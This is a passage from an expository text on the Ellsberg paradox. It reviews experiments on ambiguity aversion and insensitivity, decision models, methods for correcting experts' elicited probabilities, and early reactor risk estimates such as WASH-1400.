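The choices break the second of Savage's axioms, which he called the sure-thing principle. It applies to two bets that pay the same amount if some event happens. That amount, whatever it is, should not affect which bet a person prefers. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and on black both pay nothing, and the other two both pay $100. The choices are otherwise identical, so anyone who prefers red in the first should prefer red-or-yellow in the second. Savage wrote that, with one possible exception, he knew of no other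 principle of this kind that people accepted so readily. (The two-urn problem is less specific, because there the fault may also lie with the axiom that a person can rank all the available bets consistently.)

People break the principle here because adding the same $100 prize for yellow to both bets changes which bet has known odds. The bet on red has exactly 30 winning balls, while the bet on black has between 0 and 60. Once yellow also wins, red-or-yellow has between 30 and 90 winning balls, and black-or-yellow has exactly 60.

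### From colleagues to experiments

Ellsberg's evidence was "a large number of responses, under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". He gave no counts, and no money changed hands. The people he questioned included some leading decision theorists of the time. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, while Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them but felt guilty. Savage himself broke them when Ellsberg last tested him, and Ellsberg wrote that he had been reluctant to test him again.

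A group like this can support Ellsberg's main claim, that people who fully understand the axioms may still decide not to follow them, but it cannot show how common the pattern is.

John Chipman, who had taught Ellsberg at Harvard, had already collected experimental data. In 1957 he offered people 25 cents if they drew a match head from a box of heads and broken-off stems. In one session they chose between a box with 50 of each and a box with unknown contents, from which a sample had shown five heads and five stems. Ellsberg thought the results supported his hypothesis.

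Becker and Brownson (1964), in *What Price Ambiguity?*, treated ambiguity as a matter of degree. They told people the minimum and maximum number of red balls in each urn, varied the width of that range, and let people pay to draw from a less ambiguous urn. People paid more to avoid a wider range. This fits Ellsberg's account better than the idea that people simply dislike the word "unknown".

The size of the effect depends heavily on whether people can compare the two urns. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky (1995) asked 141 Stanford undergraduates how much they would pay for a bet that won $100 if they correctly guessed the colour of a ball. Students who saw both urns offered an average of $24.34 for the known urn and $14.85 for the unknown one. Students who saw only one urn offered $17.94 if it was the known urn and $18.42 if it was the unknown one, so the gap disappeared. Fox and Tversky concluded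 that the aversion arises because comparing the unknown urn with the known one reminds people of what they do not know.

Later experiments supported a weaker version of this conclusion. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (2001) reports that the price gap was larger when people judged the urns together, but did not reliably disappear when they judged them separately. Even the weaker version is a problem for elicitation, because a reference gamble always puts the uncertain event next to a bet with known odds, the arrangement that produces the larger gap.

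### Betting on what one knows

Experts usually mind unknown odds less in their own field than when betting on an urn of unknown contents. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, argued that people dislike unknown odds mainly when they feel ignorant, and that they like betting on their own judgement when they feel competent.

In one experiment, 55 students answered multiple-choice questions and stated how confident they were in each answer. They could then bet on the answer or on a lottery with the same chance of winning. A student who was 75% sure, for example, could bet on being right or on drawing one of 75 winning chips from a bag of 100. Ambiguity aversion predicts that people will prefer the chips, because the chance of drawing a winning chip is known exactly. Students playing for course credit did prefer the chips when they were at most 50% sure, betting on their own answer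 only 22% of the time. But when they were at least 75% sure, they bet on their answer 69% of the time. Paid students showed the same pattern less strongly.

Confidence and knowledge go together in such questions, so Heath and Tversky tried to separate them. They asked 108 students to predict events like the winner of the next Super Bowl, where even someone who follows the sport may give their best guess less than an even chance. For these low-probability predictions, students bet on their own guess 61% of the time when they felt they knew the subject and 36% of the time when they did not.

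In another experiment, the preference led students to favor bets that were less likely to win. The researchers chose 23 students who considered themselves knowledgeable about football but not about politics, or the reverse. Each student ranked sets of three bets that, by the student's own estimates, were equally likely to win: a prediction in the strong subject, a prediction in the weak one, and a draw of numbered chips. Students most often ranked the strong subject first, and they ranked the weak one lowest on average. But they were overconfident, especially in their strong subject. The chips would have won 69% of the time, compared with 60% for predictions in the strong subject.

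All these tests start from probabilities that the students stated, and those may be distorted. Heath and Tversky avoided this problem in a pricing experiment with 68 students. Some students priced a bet that paid $15 if New York and San Francisco were more than 2,500 miles apart, and others priced the opposite bet, that they were less than 2,500 miles apart. A similar pair of bets concerned the distance between Beijing and Bangkok, about which the students presumably knew less. Across twelve such comparisons, the students offered an average of $7.12 for bets on familiar subjects and $5.96 for bets on unfamiliar ones. Beliefs about distances cannot explain this difference, because anything that makes one bet in a pair better makes the opposite bet worse.

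Heath and Tversky explain this preference by the credit or blame that comes with a bet. Someone who knows football can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset, while someone who knows nothing about it gets little credit for a lucky guess and looks foolish after a wrong one. Whatever the reason, the preference can bias probabilities elicited with the reference gamble. An engineer proud of knowing the plant may prefer to bet on it even when the wheel offers a slightly better chance, and the interviewer will then record too high a probability. If the question falls outside the engineer's field, the recorded probability may be too low.

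### Unlikely gains and losses

Ellsberg's urns offer gains with a chance of a third, a half or two thirds. Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen reviewed the later experiments in 2015 and found that people typically dislike unknown odds when gains are at least moderately likely. For unlikely gains people often prefer unknown odds, and for losses they are often neutral or prefer unknown odds. Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Trautmann compared these conditions systematically in 2018 and again found aversion to unknown odds for moderately likely gains, but mostly neutrality or a preference for unknown odds in the other conditions.

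Suppose one urn has ten balls of each of ten colours, and another has 100 balls of the same colours in unknown proportion. A bet that wins money if a green ball is drawn has a 10% chance in the known urn. The unknown urn might contain no green balls, but it might also contain 50, and many people find that possibility attractive. They seem to shift the unknown chance from 10% towards 50%. This is ambiguity insensitivity, the tendency to treat unlikely and likely ambiguous events too much alike. For a bet on any colour except green, which has a 90% chance in the known urn, the same tendency makes the unknown urn look worse.

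If an analyst elicits the probability of a rare accident with a bet that pays if it happens, the bet offers an unlikely gain. The usual assumption that dislike of ambiguity lowers the elicited probability may therefore be wrong for the events that most concern risk analysts.

### Two models of the choices

Economists have proposed many alternatives to Savage's theory that allow for the common choices. One of the best known is the maxmin model, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. A person in this model considers a set of possible probabilities, calculates the lowest expected utility each bet could have under them, and picks the bet for which that minimum is highest.

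Suppose the person considers every mixture of black and yellow balls possible and judges each bet by its worst case. Red wins with 30 of the 90 balls whatever the mixture, but black cannot win if the urn has no black balls, so the person chooses red. Black-or-yellow always wins with 60 balls, but red-or-yellow wins with only 30 if there are no yellow balls, so the person chooses black-or-yellow. These two choices are the common pattern, and they do not conflict because the person judges black by one mixture and red-or-yellow by another.

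With such a wide set, the model is too pessimistic. The worst case for black is worth nothing, so the person would rather bet on a single marked ball out of 90 than on black. Hardly anyone would do that. One remedy is to narrow the set, for example to mixtures with between 20 and 40 black balls, which raises the worst case for black to 20/90. Ellsberg's own remedy was to average the worst case with the person's best estimate, giving the estimate more weight the more confident the person is in it. If the best estimate is 30 black balls and carries a weight of one quarter, the bet on black is worth as much as a known chance of

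¼ × 30/90 + ¾ × 0 = 1/12.

With a weight of three quarters, it is worth as much as a known 1/4 chance, much closer to the 1/3 for red. Someone fully confident in the estimate would be indifferent between the two colours, as Savage's theory predicts.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth model in 2005. It replaces the worst case with an average over all the possibilities that gives more weight to the bad ones. If the utility of $100 is 1 and that of nothing is 0, the expected utility of a bet is its chance of winning. The person assigns a probability to each possible urn, applies a curved function φ to the chance of winning with that urn, and averages the results using those probabilities. If φ flattens out as the chance of winning rises, a fall in that chance lowers φ by more than an equal rise increases it, so the person dislikes ambiguity.

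For a small example, take φ(x) = √x and a person who thinks that 0, 30 and 60 black balls are equally likely. The bet on red has a chance of 1/3 in every case, so its value is √(1/3) = 0.577. For black, the chance is 0, 1/3 or 2/3, and the value is

(√0 + √(1/3) + √(2/3)) / 3 = 0.465.

So the person prefers red. Black-or-yellow has a value of √(2/3) = 0.816. Red-or-yellow has a chance of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, and its value is

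(√1 + √(2/3) + √(1/3)) / 3 = 0.798.

So the person prefers the bet on black-or-yellow. Squaring each bet's value converts it back into a matching probability, which is the known chance of winning that the person finds as attractive as the bet.

| Bet | Possible chances of winning | Worst case (maxmin) | Matching probability (smooth example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 33% |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 22% |
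| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 64% |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 67% |

An interviewer using a wheel would record 22% for black and 64% for not-black, which add up to 86%. Yet the person in the example has ordinary beliefs. Averaged over the three urns, they give black a probability of 1/3 and not-black 2/3. The curve causes the 14-point shortfall.

The two models therefore differ on what an interviewer could hope to find. In the smooth model, a person's choices reflect both a probability and a dislike of unknown odds, and the analyst might be able to remove the effect of the dislike. On the most natural reading of the maxmin model, the person has only a range of probabilities, and any single number is partly the interviewer's creation. In their survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe ambiguity as a challenge to the hypothesis that subjective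 probabilities can represent a person's beliefs at all. The urn choices cannot show whether people have a single underlying probability, because both models account for them. In the simple forms used here, neither model explains why many people prefer unknown odds for unlikely gains.

### Mistake or reasonable caution

Raiffa, who had felt guilty about his own choices, published an argument against them in the same journal issue as Ellsberg's paper. The argument uses the three-colour urn and a fair coin. Under plan A, the person bets on red if the coin lands heads and on black-or-yellow if it lands tails. Under plan B, the person bets on black if it lands heads and on red-or-yellow if it lands tails. However the coin lands, plan A gives anyone with the common preferences the bet they prefer, so they should apparently prefer plan A to plan B.

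But there is no reason to prefer plan A, because the chance of winning is one half under both plans, whatever the colour of the ball. Under plan A, a red ball wins if the coin lands heads, and a black or yellow ball wins if it lands tails. Under plan B, a black ball wins with heads, and a red or yellow ball wins with tails.

Ellsberg replied in his doctoral thesis that the coin changes the problem. The two ambiguous bets in plan B hedge each other, because an urn with few black balls is bad for the bet on black and good for the bet on red-or-yellow. Similarly, a person may dislike owning shares in an umbrella company or a sun-cream company alone, but be happy to own both. The reply works only for someone who rejects the step from "better with heads and better with tails" to "better", which is very close to the sure-thing principle. The coin is also less useful outside the laboratory, because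 a town cannot toss one to decide whether it will gain or lose from an accident at the plant.

An objection based on a sequence of trades is harder to answer. Suppose a person with the common preferences holds the bet on red-or-yellow and pays $1 to exchange it for black-or-yellow. Somebody then draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is, the person wins $100, as they would have with the original bet, and has lost the $1. If it is not, the person now holds a bet on black. If they still prefer red to black, they pay another $1 to switch to red, and have spent $2 to hold the same bet they would have had without trading.

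A careful person could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to refuse the second trade and keeping to that decision, but they would have to turn down an exchange that looks attractive when the offer comes. As in the sure-loss argument, the loss matters mainly because it shows that the person evaluates the same two bets differently depending on when they choose.

Ellsberg also imagined a critic who complains that cautious people count the worst cases twice. Their best estimate already gives the bad possibilities their proper weight, so adding more looks like simple pessimism. His cautious person answers that the estimate rests on very little information. They would bet on it for pennies, but when the stakes are high they also want to know how much they could reasonably expect to lose. A rule that takes this possible loss into account leads them to choose actions that turn out tolerably well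 under many different odds. Ellsberg saw no obvious reason to think they would do worse in the long run.

This is a good argument for caution in decisions, but it does not show that the cautious person's probability for black is 22%, and Ellsberg did not claim it did. He said that his subject only acts as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests, and does not expect it to happen. An analyst can accept such caution in the person who decides whether to build the plant and still want to keep it out of the engineer's estimate.

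The defenders have another argument, based on how Savage justified his axioms. He asked readers to consider whether, on reflection, they wanted to follow them, rather than deriving them from logic. If thoughtful people reflect and decline, the axioms lose some of that support. Paul Slovic and Tversky tested this in 1974 with a small group of students, using Ellsberg's problem and an earlier one by the French economist Maurice Allais, in which all the odds are known but many people still break the sure-thing principle. After choosing, the students read an argument for the opposite choice and could change their minds. Most of those who had broken the principle kept their original choices.

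Almost half a century later, *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* describes a repetition of the test with 147 people and real incentives, using problems like Allais's. Some participants again violated the principle after hearing the arguments. This is evidence that the case for the principle does not persuade everybody, but it is weaker evidence that the violators are right, because people also stick to ordinary mistakes after someone explains them. The repetition also provides little evidence about ambiguity in particular, since the odds in Allais's problems are known.

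Yoram Halevy looked for a mistake that might explain the aversion. The mix of red and black balls in a ten-ball urn can be unknown, or a lottery can decide it. Suppose someone draws one of eleven tickets, numbered 0 to 10, and puts that number of red balls in the urn. The average number of red balls is five, so the chance of drawing red is one half, the same as for an urn with five red balls and five black ones. A person who pays less for the urn filled by lottery than for the evenly split urn has either made an arithmetic error or dislikes two-stage lotteries.

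Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked people to price both of these urns, as well as an unknown urn and one that a lottery made either all red or all black. Attitudes to ambiguity and to two-stage lotteries were closely linked. Almost everyone who treated the two-stage lotteries as equivalent to a simple one was also indifferent to ambiguity. This suggests that many people avoid the unknown urn because they cannot, or do not, combine two layers of chance, in which case much of their apparent caution is difficulty with calculation.

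Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, in *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, found a considerably weaker link. Most of their subjects who were neutral towards ambiguity did not treat the two-stage lotteries as equivalent to simple ones. Almost a quarter of those who did treat them as equivalent were not neutral towards ambiguity. All of these came from the part of the sample with more quantitative training, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain their attitude to ambiguity. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most of the students and policymakers tested handled two-stage lotteries correctly if the numbers were simple enough. The link with ambiguity was much stronger when they had to supply the second layer of probabilities themselves.

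Error therefore seems to explain some but not all of the aversion. Fox and Tversky's result perhaps weakens the defence more than Halevy's does, because a considered policy of caution should not depend so much on whether there is another urn to compare. Ellsberg also admitted that his rule favours familiar courses of action over new ones whose consequences are ambiguous, sometimes even when the familiar course is very risky. He thought some people would see this as a reason to adopt the rule and others as a reason to reject it.

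Savage never published a systematic reply. In 1962 he wrote to de Finetti that there might be some truth in what Ellsberg was trying to say, but that he found the subject very hard to think clearly about. A year later he admitted to another economist that his assumptions might be unsatisfactory, but said he did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones.

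## Separating an expert's belief from the dislike of ambiguity

In the earlier example, the engineer was indifferent between a bet on a long shutdown and a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls out of 100, so the interviewer recorded a probability of 0.30. That figure is a matching probability, so it reflects both how likely the engineer thinks a long shutdown is and how they feel about unknown odds.

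A bet on the opposite event reveals part of the problem. Suppose the interviewer offers the same prize if the plant gets through its first year without an unplanned shutdown of more than seven days, and the engineer is indifferent at 55 red balls. As with the bets on black and not-black in the three-colour urn, the two answers add up to less than 1, here 0.85.

Dividing both answers by 0.85, which gives 35% and 65%, recovers the expert's beliefs only if the distortion shrinks every answer in the same proportion. Ambiguity insensitivity raises low answers and lowers high ones, and the two errors can cancel in the sum. For example, a person who believes that an event has a 10% chance might match it to 20 balls and its opposite to 80, so the answers add up to 1 even though both are wrong.

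### Three events and six bets

*Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced two indexes that measure aversion and insensitivity without knowing the person's beliefs. The interviewer divides the possibilities into three events, exactly one of which will happen, and finds the matching probability for each event and for each pair. For the plant, the events could depend on the length of the year's longest unplanned shutdown. The answers below are invented.

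| The bet pays if the longest shutdown lasts | Matching probability |
|---|---|
| One day or less | 0.40 |
| More than one day, up to seven | 0.20 |
| More than seven days | 0.30 |
| Seven days or less | 0.55 |
| More than one day | 0.45 |
| One day or less, or more than seven | 0.65 |

The average for the three single events is s = 0.30, and the average for the three pairs is c = 0.55.

If the engineer did not mind unknown odds, the three single answers would be ordinary probabilities, which add up to 1 and average 1/3. Each event belongs to two of the three pairs, so the answers for the pairs would add up to 2 and average 2/3. Neither average depends on the engineer's beliefs, so any departure from 1/3 or 2/3 reflects the engineer's attitude to ambiguity.

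The aversion index is

b = 1 − c − s = 1 − 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.15.

It is 0 for a person who is neutral towards ambiguity, and it would reach 1 for somebody who would not give up even the smallest known chance for any of the six bets. The insensitivity index is

a = 3 × (1/3 − (c − s)) = 3 × (1/3 − 0.25) = 0.25.

A neutral person's answers for the pairs exceed their answers for single events by an average of 1/3, which gives a = 0. Someone who gave the same answer to all six questions would have a = 1.

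Many people also misjudge known chances, for example by overweighting a one-in-a-hundred chance of drawing a red ball. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, proved that under a broad class of theories this does not affect the result, because matching probabilities capture only how a person treats unknown odds differently from known ones. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021), in *Belief hedges*, extended the method beyond this division into three, to other sets of events for which the expert's unknown beliefs cancel out.

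### From the indexes back to a belief

The indexes describe the engineer's attitude, and the analyst still needs the engineer's belief. This takes a further assumption about how the matching probability m depends on the belief P. The simplest is a straight line,

m = τ + σP,

for any event that is neither impossible nor certain. Averaging over the single events gives s = τ + σ/3, and averaging over the pairs gives c = τ + 2σ/3. It follows that σ = 1 − a and τ = (a − b)/2, so for this engineer

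m = 0.05 + 0.75P, or P = (m − 0.05)/0.75.

The 0.30 that the interviewer recorded for a long shutdown becomes a belief of 0.33. The corrected figures for the other two single events are 0.47 and 0.20. The three corrected figures add up to 1, but the formula guarantees this, so the total is not evidence that they are accurate.

| Belief | Matching probability |
|---|---|
| 90% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
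| 20% | 20% |
| 4% | 8% |
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% |

This engineer dislikes ambiguity overall, but a reference gamble would overstate any belief below 20%. A belief of 4% would appear as 8%, and a belief of 1 in 1,000 would appear as about 1 in 20.

For answers near the bottom of the table, a small error in τ can greatly distort the correction. Suppose the engineer gives the 5.1% in the last row and the analyst has misjudged τ by one percentage point. If τ is actually 0.04, the engineer's belief is about 1.4%, fourteen times what the analyst reports. If τ is 0.06, the formula gives a negative probability. No interviewer can measure a person's point of indifference precisely enough to rule out errors of this size.

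The straight line is also least believable near zero. An impossible event has a matching probability of 0, so the line has to jump from 0 to 5% as soon as the event has any chance at all. The engineer would then value a bet on a meteorite hitting the control room as highly as a bet on drawing one of five red balls from a hundred. Real answers must fall below the line at some point as events become less likely. In the first version of their paper, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016) warned that the indexes work well only if none of the three events is very unlikely. An analyst who divides the future into catastrophe and two milder outcomes breaks that condition.

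Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes*, studied how people treat such unlikely events. They filled a bag with numbered tickets and told 99 students only that the numbers lay between 1 and 200. Each student chose six numbers and considered bets on one to six of them. About half the students could win €300, and the others started with €300 and could lose it. A student who was neutral to ambiguity and thought all the numbers equally likely would have given a matching probability of 0.5% for one number and 3% for six, but the great majority gave higher answers.

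Some students may have had favourite numbers, so the researchers also compared the answers with each other. They added the matching probabilities of two separate events and subtracted that of the combined event. On a straight line the difference is

(τ + σP) + (τ + σQ) − (τ + σ(P + Q)) = τ,

where P and Q are the beliefs about the two events. The median difference was between 0.15 and 0.45 percentage points for gains and between 0.75 and 0.95 for losses, far below the 5 points in the engineer's example. The list of possible answers stopped at 5.5% and had its finest steps around the neutral value, which may have kept the differences down.

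About a third of the students were close to neutral throughout, while roughly a tenth showed differences of around 5 percentage points, so an analyst would have to measure each expert separately. Even the smaller distortions matter for rare events, because adding 0.45 percentage points to a belief of 1 in 1,000 raises it to 5.5 in 1,000.

### What the correction recovers

An experiment with newly listed companies makes it possible to compare corrected beliefs with actual price changes. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Learning under ambiguity*, asked 64 finance students for the lowest price at which they would sell options on unnamed shares. Each option paid €20 for one of three outcomes on the share's 21st trading day: a rise of more than 0.5%, a fall of more than 0.5%, or a change in between. The students set their prices after seeing no earlier share prices, a week of daily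 returns, or a month of daily returns.

With no earlier prices to go on, the median student asked €8.50 for an option that paid if the price rose, €7.50 for one that paid if it fell, and €7.50 for one that paid if it landed in between. As shares of the €20 payoff, these prices imply chances of 42.5%, 37.5% and 37.5%, which add up to 117.5%. The median price for an option that paid unless the price fell was €12.50, which adds up to exactly €20 with the €7.50 for a fall. Comparing only these two prices would therefore have missed the excess.

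The researchers corrected the prices using the same straight line. After the students had seen a month of returns, their corrected beliefs were about 33% for a rise, 36% for a small change and 31% for a fall, close to the actual shares among 328 companies. This match is encouraging, but events with a chance of about one in three need little correction, and the figures are for the group. When analyzing individual students in the one-month condition, the researchers had to leave out 18 of the 64, because they priced the options inconsistently or because the method gave them probabilities below 0 or above 1.

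More information reduced the students' insensitivity. The median index fell from 0.32 with no earlier prices to 0.19 with a month of them, while pessimism hardly changed. Time pressure increased insensitivity in the 2016 version of the three-event paper, in which Baillon and colleagues had 104 students bet on movements of the Amsterdam stock index, some with a limit of 25 seconds per question. The insensitivity index was 0.34 with the limit and about 0.15 without it, and aversion did not change. An interviewer can therefore reduce part of the distortion by giving experts time and evidence. A correction measured on ordinary shutdowns may also be too small for a type of accident that the engineer knows less about.

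Nor does the corrected figure have to be a belief that the engineer holds. The answers also fit a relative of the maxmin model, in which a person starts from a baseline probability but trusts it only in part. With a = 0.25, the person gives the baseline a weight of 75% and treats the remaining 25% as completely open. A baseline of 1 in 1,000 then becomes a range from 0.075% to just over 25%. If the person gives the bottom of this range a weight of 0.8 and the top a weight of 0.2, the matching probability is

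0.8 × 0.075% + 0.2 × 25.075% = 5.075%,

exactly as on the straight line. *Learning under ambiguity* notes that the two interpretations are mathematically equivalent, so the bets cannot show which is right. The difference matters to whoever reads the report. "One in 1,000" is a fair summary of the first engineer's opinion and a misleading one of the second's, who is not prepared to rule out one in four.

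Extra questions might help separate an expert's belief from their dislike of ambiguity. In *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, Luca Henkel measured matching probabilities and also asked people for their best guess and then how precise they thought it was. An interviewer could ask an expert the same questions, though an expert who misjudges small probabilities may also misjudge how precise their guess is.

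### Households, negotiators and insurers

In the largest of these samples, Dimmock and colleagues tested 666 members of a representative household panel in the Netherlands, using urns and a prize of €15. The table shows the chance a neutral person would assign to each bet and the answers people gave.

| Neutral chance | Average matching probability | Median matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 10% |
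| 50% | 40% | 39% |
| 90% | 69% | 89% |

The average indexes were b = 0.12 and a = 0.41. A line fitted to the average answers is roughly m = 0.14 + 0.59P, which implies that the average respondent would match a one-in-a-million event to 14 balls out of 100. But the median respondent was almost neutral about both the unlikely and the likely bet, and people with extreme answers pulled the averages towards the middle. Using the average line to correct the median answer of 10% would give a probability of about −7%.

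The answers were also noisy. When the researchers made the known urn 20% better or worse than a person's point of indifference, about 20% of people contradicted their earlier answer in one test and 34% in the other, though a programming error made some of these choices closer than intended. Another part of the panel answered without real money at stake, and its average aversion index was only 0.07. People with little education accounted for almost all of the difference from the group that played for real money, so it may not apply to experts. The difference could still matter, because questions about catastrophes are nearly always hypothetical.

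In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti (2020) tested 80 negotiators from 49 countries at the 2015 climate conference in Paris and found them generally averse to ambiguity, even though they deal with uncertainty for a living. The experiment was part of the research behind *Ellsberg Re-revisited*. One urn resembled a dispute among scientists, in that the negotiators weren't told its contents but were given different assessments by two "experts". Negotiators with more quantitative training handled two-stage lotteries differently, but their attitude to ambiguity was much the same. All the bets were on coloured balls, and Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that negotiators might behave differently in a field where they feel competent, so the results can't be used to correct a negotiator's estimate of, say, sea-level rise.

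Insurers lose money if the event happens, so their dislike of ambiguity raises the probability implied by their prices. In experiments that Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther published in 1989, professional actuaries asked for higher premiums against an unlikely loss when its probability was ambiguous. Suppose an insurer charges $1,000 to cover a loss of $100,000 that has a known chance of 1%, and $1,300 when 1% is only a best estimate (invented figures). An analyst who reads the second premium as a probability will conclude that the insurer believes the chance is 1.3%. If the event brought a prize instead of a loss, the same dislike of ambiguity would push the implied probability below 1%. The aversion and insensitivity indexes apply to gains, so an analyst cannot simply use them to correct premiums.

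The reason for the ambiguity can also affect how much insurers charge. Laure Cabantous, Denis Hilton, Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan compared two cases in a 2011 experiment with American insurers. In one, the expert groups agreed on a range of probabilities, and in the other, each group gave a precise figure but the figures differed. The insurers charged more in both cases than for a known probability. They tended to charge most for floods and hurricanes when the experts disagreed, but for house fires they tended to charge more when the experts agreed on a range. Averaging the experts' figures would hide this distinction.

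None of these studies measured the two indexes for experts judging a rare catastrophe. The results from students, Dutch households and negotiators betting on balls show that the distortion exists and varies between people, but they do not provide a correction for a reactor engineer's probability estimates.

### Comparing bets on the same plant

An interviewer can also leave out the urn and ask the expert to compare two bets that are both ambiguous. Baillon (2008) tested such a method in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*. Two events are exchangeable for a person who doesn't mind which one carries the prize. If exactly one must happen, the person considers each to have a probability of one half.

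For the plant, the interviewer could ask about the highest pressure in the main vessel during the first year. The engineer names a pressure at which a bet on "higher" is just as attractive as a bet on "lower". The engineer then splits the range above that pressure in the same way, which gives a range with a probability of one quarter, then one eighth, and so on. Both bets concern the same vessel, so a dislike of unknown odds should make them equally less attractive. In Baillon's experiment, a preference for betting on some sources of uncertainty over others did not distort the answers, but the probabilities did not always add up as they should. The method also resembles the splitting technique that the SRI interviewers distrusted because it gave ranges that were too narrow.

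Answers can also be manipulated, because each question builds on the previous answer. An engineer who notices this could name too low a pressure at the first step, so that later bets on the upper part are more likely to pay. In *Eliciting and estimating valid subjective probabilities*, Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw designed an experiment around the suspicion that people will answer strategically if they see that the questions are linked, and otherwise state their real beliefs.

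Rare events require many splits, with ten needed to reach a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the engineer places each split slightly too high, so that they believe the upper part has a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.50, the final range has a probability of 0.45¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,900. The interviewer's figure of 1 in 1,024 is then almost three times too high. Some catastrophes also have no scale to split, because they depend on whether a particular mechanism exists at all.

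The method also assumes that the engineer finds both parts of a split equally ambiguous. This assumption may fail at the top of the range, where the engineer has no experience of the pressures or of how the equipment responds to them. *Learning under ambiguity* reports that an earlier set of experiments supported the assumption in every test except one, which used hypothetical bets on an unfamiliar subject. Questions about unprecedented catastrophes usually have both features.

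## Risk estimates for new technologies: reactors, the Space Shuttle and a particle collider

People who cannot tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 in an interview may still be able to calculate one. Engineers break a rare accident into ordinary failures, such as a pump that does not start, look up how often those happen in other machines, and combine the rates. Physicists can sometimes estimate a risk from theory and astronomical observations. The estimates for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle can be checked against their later accident records. An estimate of the risk that a particle collider destroys the Earth cannot be checked this way, because nobody would survive to record the accident.

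### Event trees and fault trees

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory described a reactor accident that could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident in the range of one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). It added that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

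In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission ordered a calculation of the risk of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years, at a cost of $4 million. The commission's successor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published their work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400. By then, American reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. That record alone rules out only meltdown risks above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year.

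The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure and traces what could happen next. Suppose a large pipe in the cooling system breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The tree splits at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, where each branch's probability depends on what has already happened.

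A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. The study's example is a loss of electric power to the safety systems, which need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls. Losing either current causes the failure, so the analyst adds the two probabilities. The alternating current fails only if the public grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those probabilities. If the grid fails in 2% of such emergencies and the diesels in 5%, the chance of losing alternating current is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. If the direct current also has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about 0.002.

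This figure then goes into the event tree. Suppose that the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when it has power, and never works without it. (Except for the two failure rates of 0.001, the figures are invented.)

| After the pipe breaks | Result | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling both work | Fuel stays intact | 1 in 1,000 |
| Power works, cooling fails | Fuel melts | 1 in 100,000 |
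| Power fails, so cooling fails too | Fuel melts | 1 in 500,000 |

The last two rows add up to a yearly risk of about 1 in 83,000, although nobody has seen this accident and the rarest failure in the calculation happens 1 time in 1,000.

Multiplying the probabilities of failure is valid only if the failures are independent or the analyst accounts for how they are connected. Suppose the cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 100, the figure used above. Now suppose the same technician services both pumps and, one time in 50, leaves a valve shut on each. The chance of losing the cooling rises to about 3%, and the yearly risk of a melted core to about 1 in 31,500. Rasmussen's team knew that earlier calculations of this kind had predicted far fewer failures than people saw, and they spent much of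 their effort looking for shared causes like this one.

### One core melt in 20,000 years

The team estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980. They gave their accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. They put the yearly chance that an accident at one of the 100 reactors would kill at least 1,000 people soon afterwards at one in a million, and noted that a meteorite was equally likely to kill that many.

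Reactors had not run long enough to supply most of the component failure rates, so the team took many from coal and oil plants and chemical works. The range for each rate typically spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and a few spanned a factor of 1,000. Specialists used their judgement to raise the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam. The shape of the trees also depended on judgement, since two analysts could draw quite different trees for the same system. The team left out sabotage because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability, and they admitted that nobody can prove that a tree contains every important path to failure.

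One useful check was possible where failure rates had been measured for a whole safety system, and the calculated rates came close to the measured ones. This resembles scoring experts on questions with known answers, but it tests only the estimates for safety systems, not those for complete accidents.

The NRC later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. But according to the NRC's summary, they believed that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, an interviewer asked Lewis whether this meant that the findings might be right but there was no way of measuring whether they were, and he replied, "That's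 exactly right."

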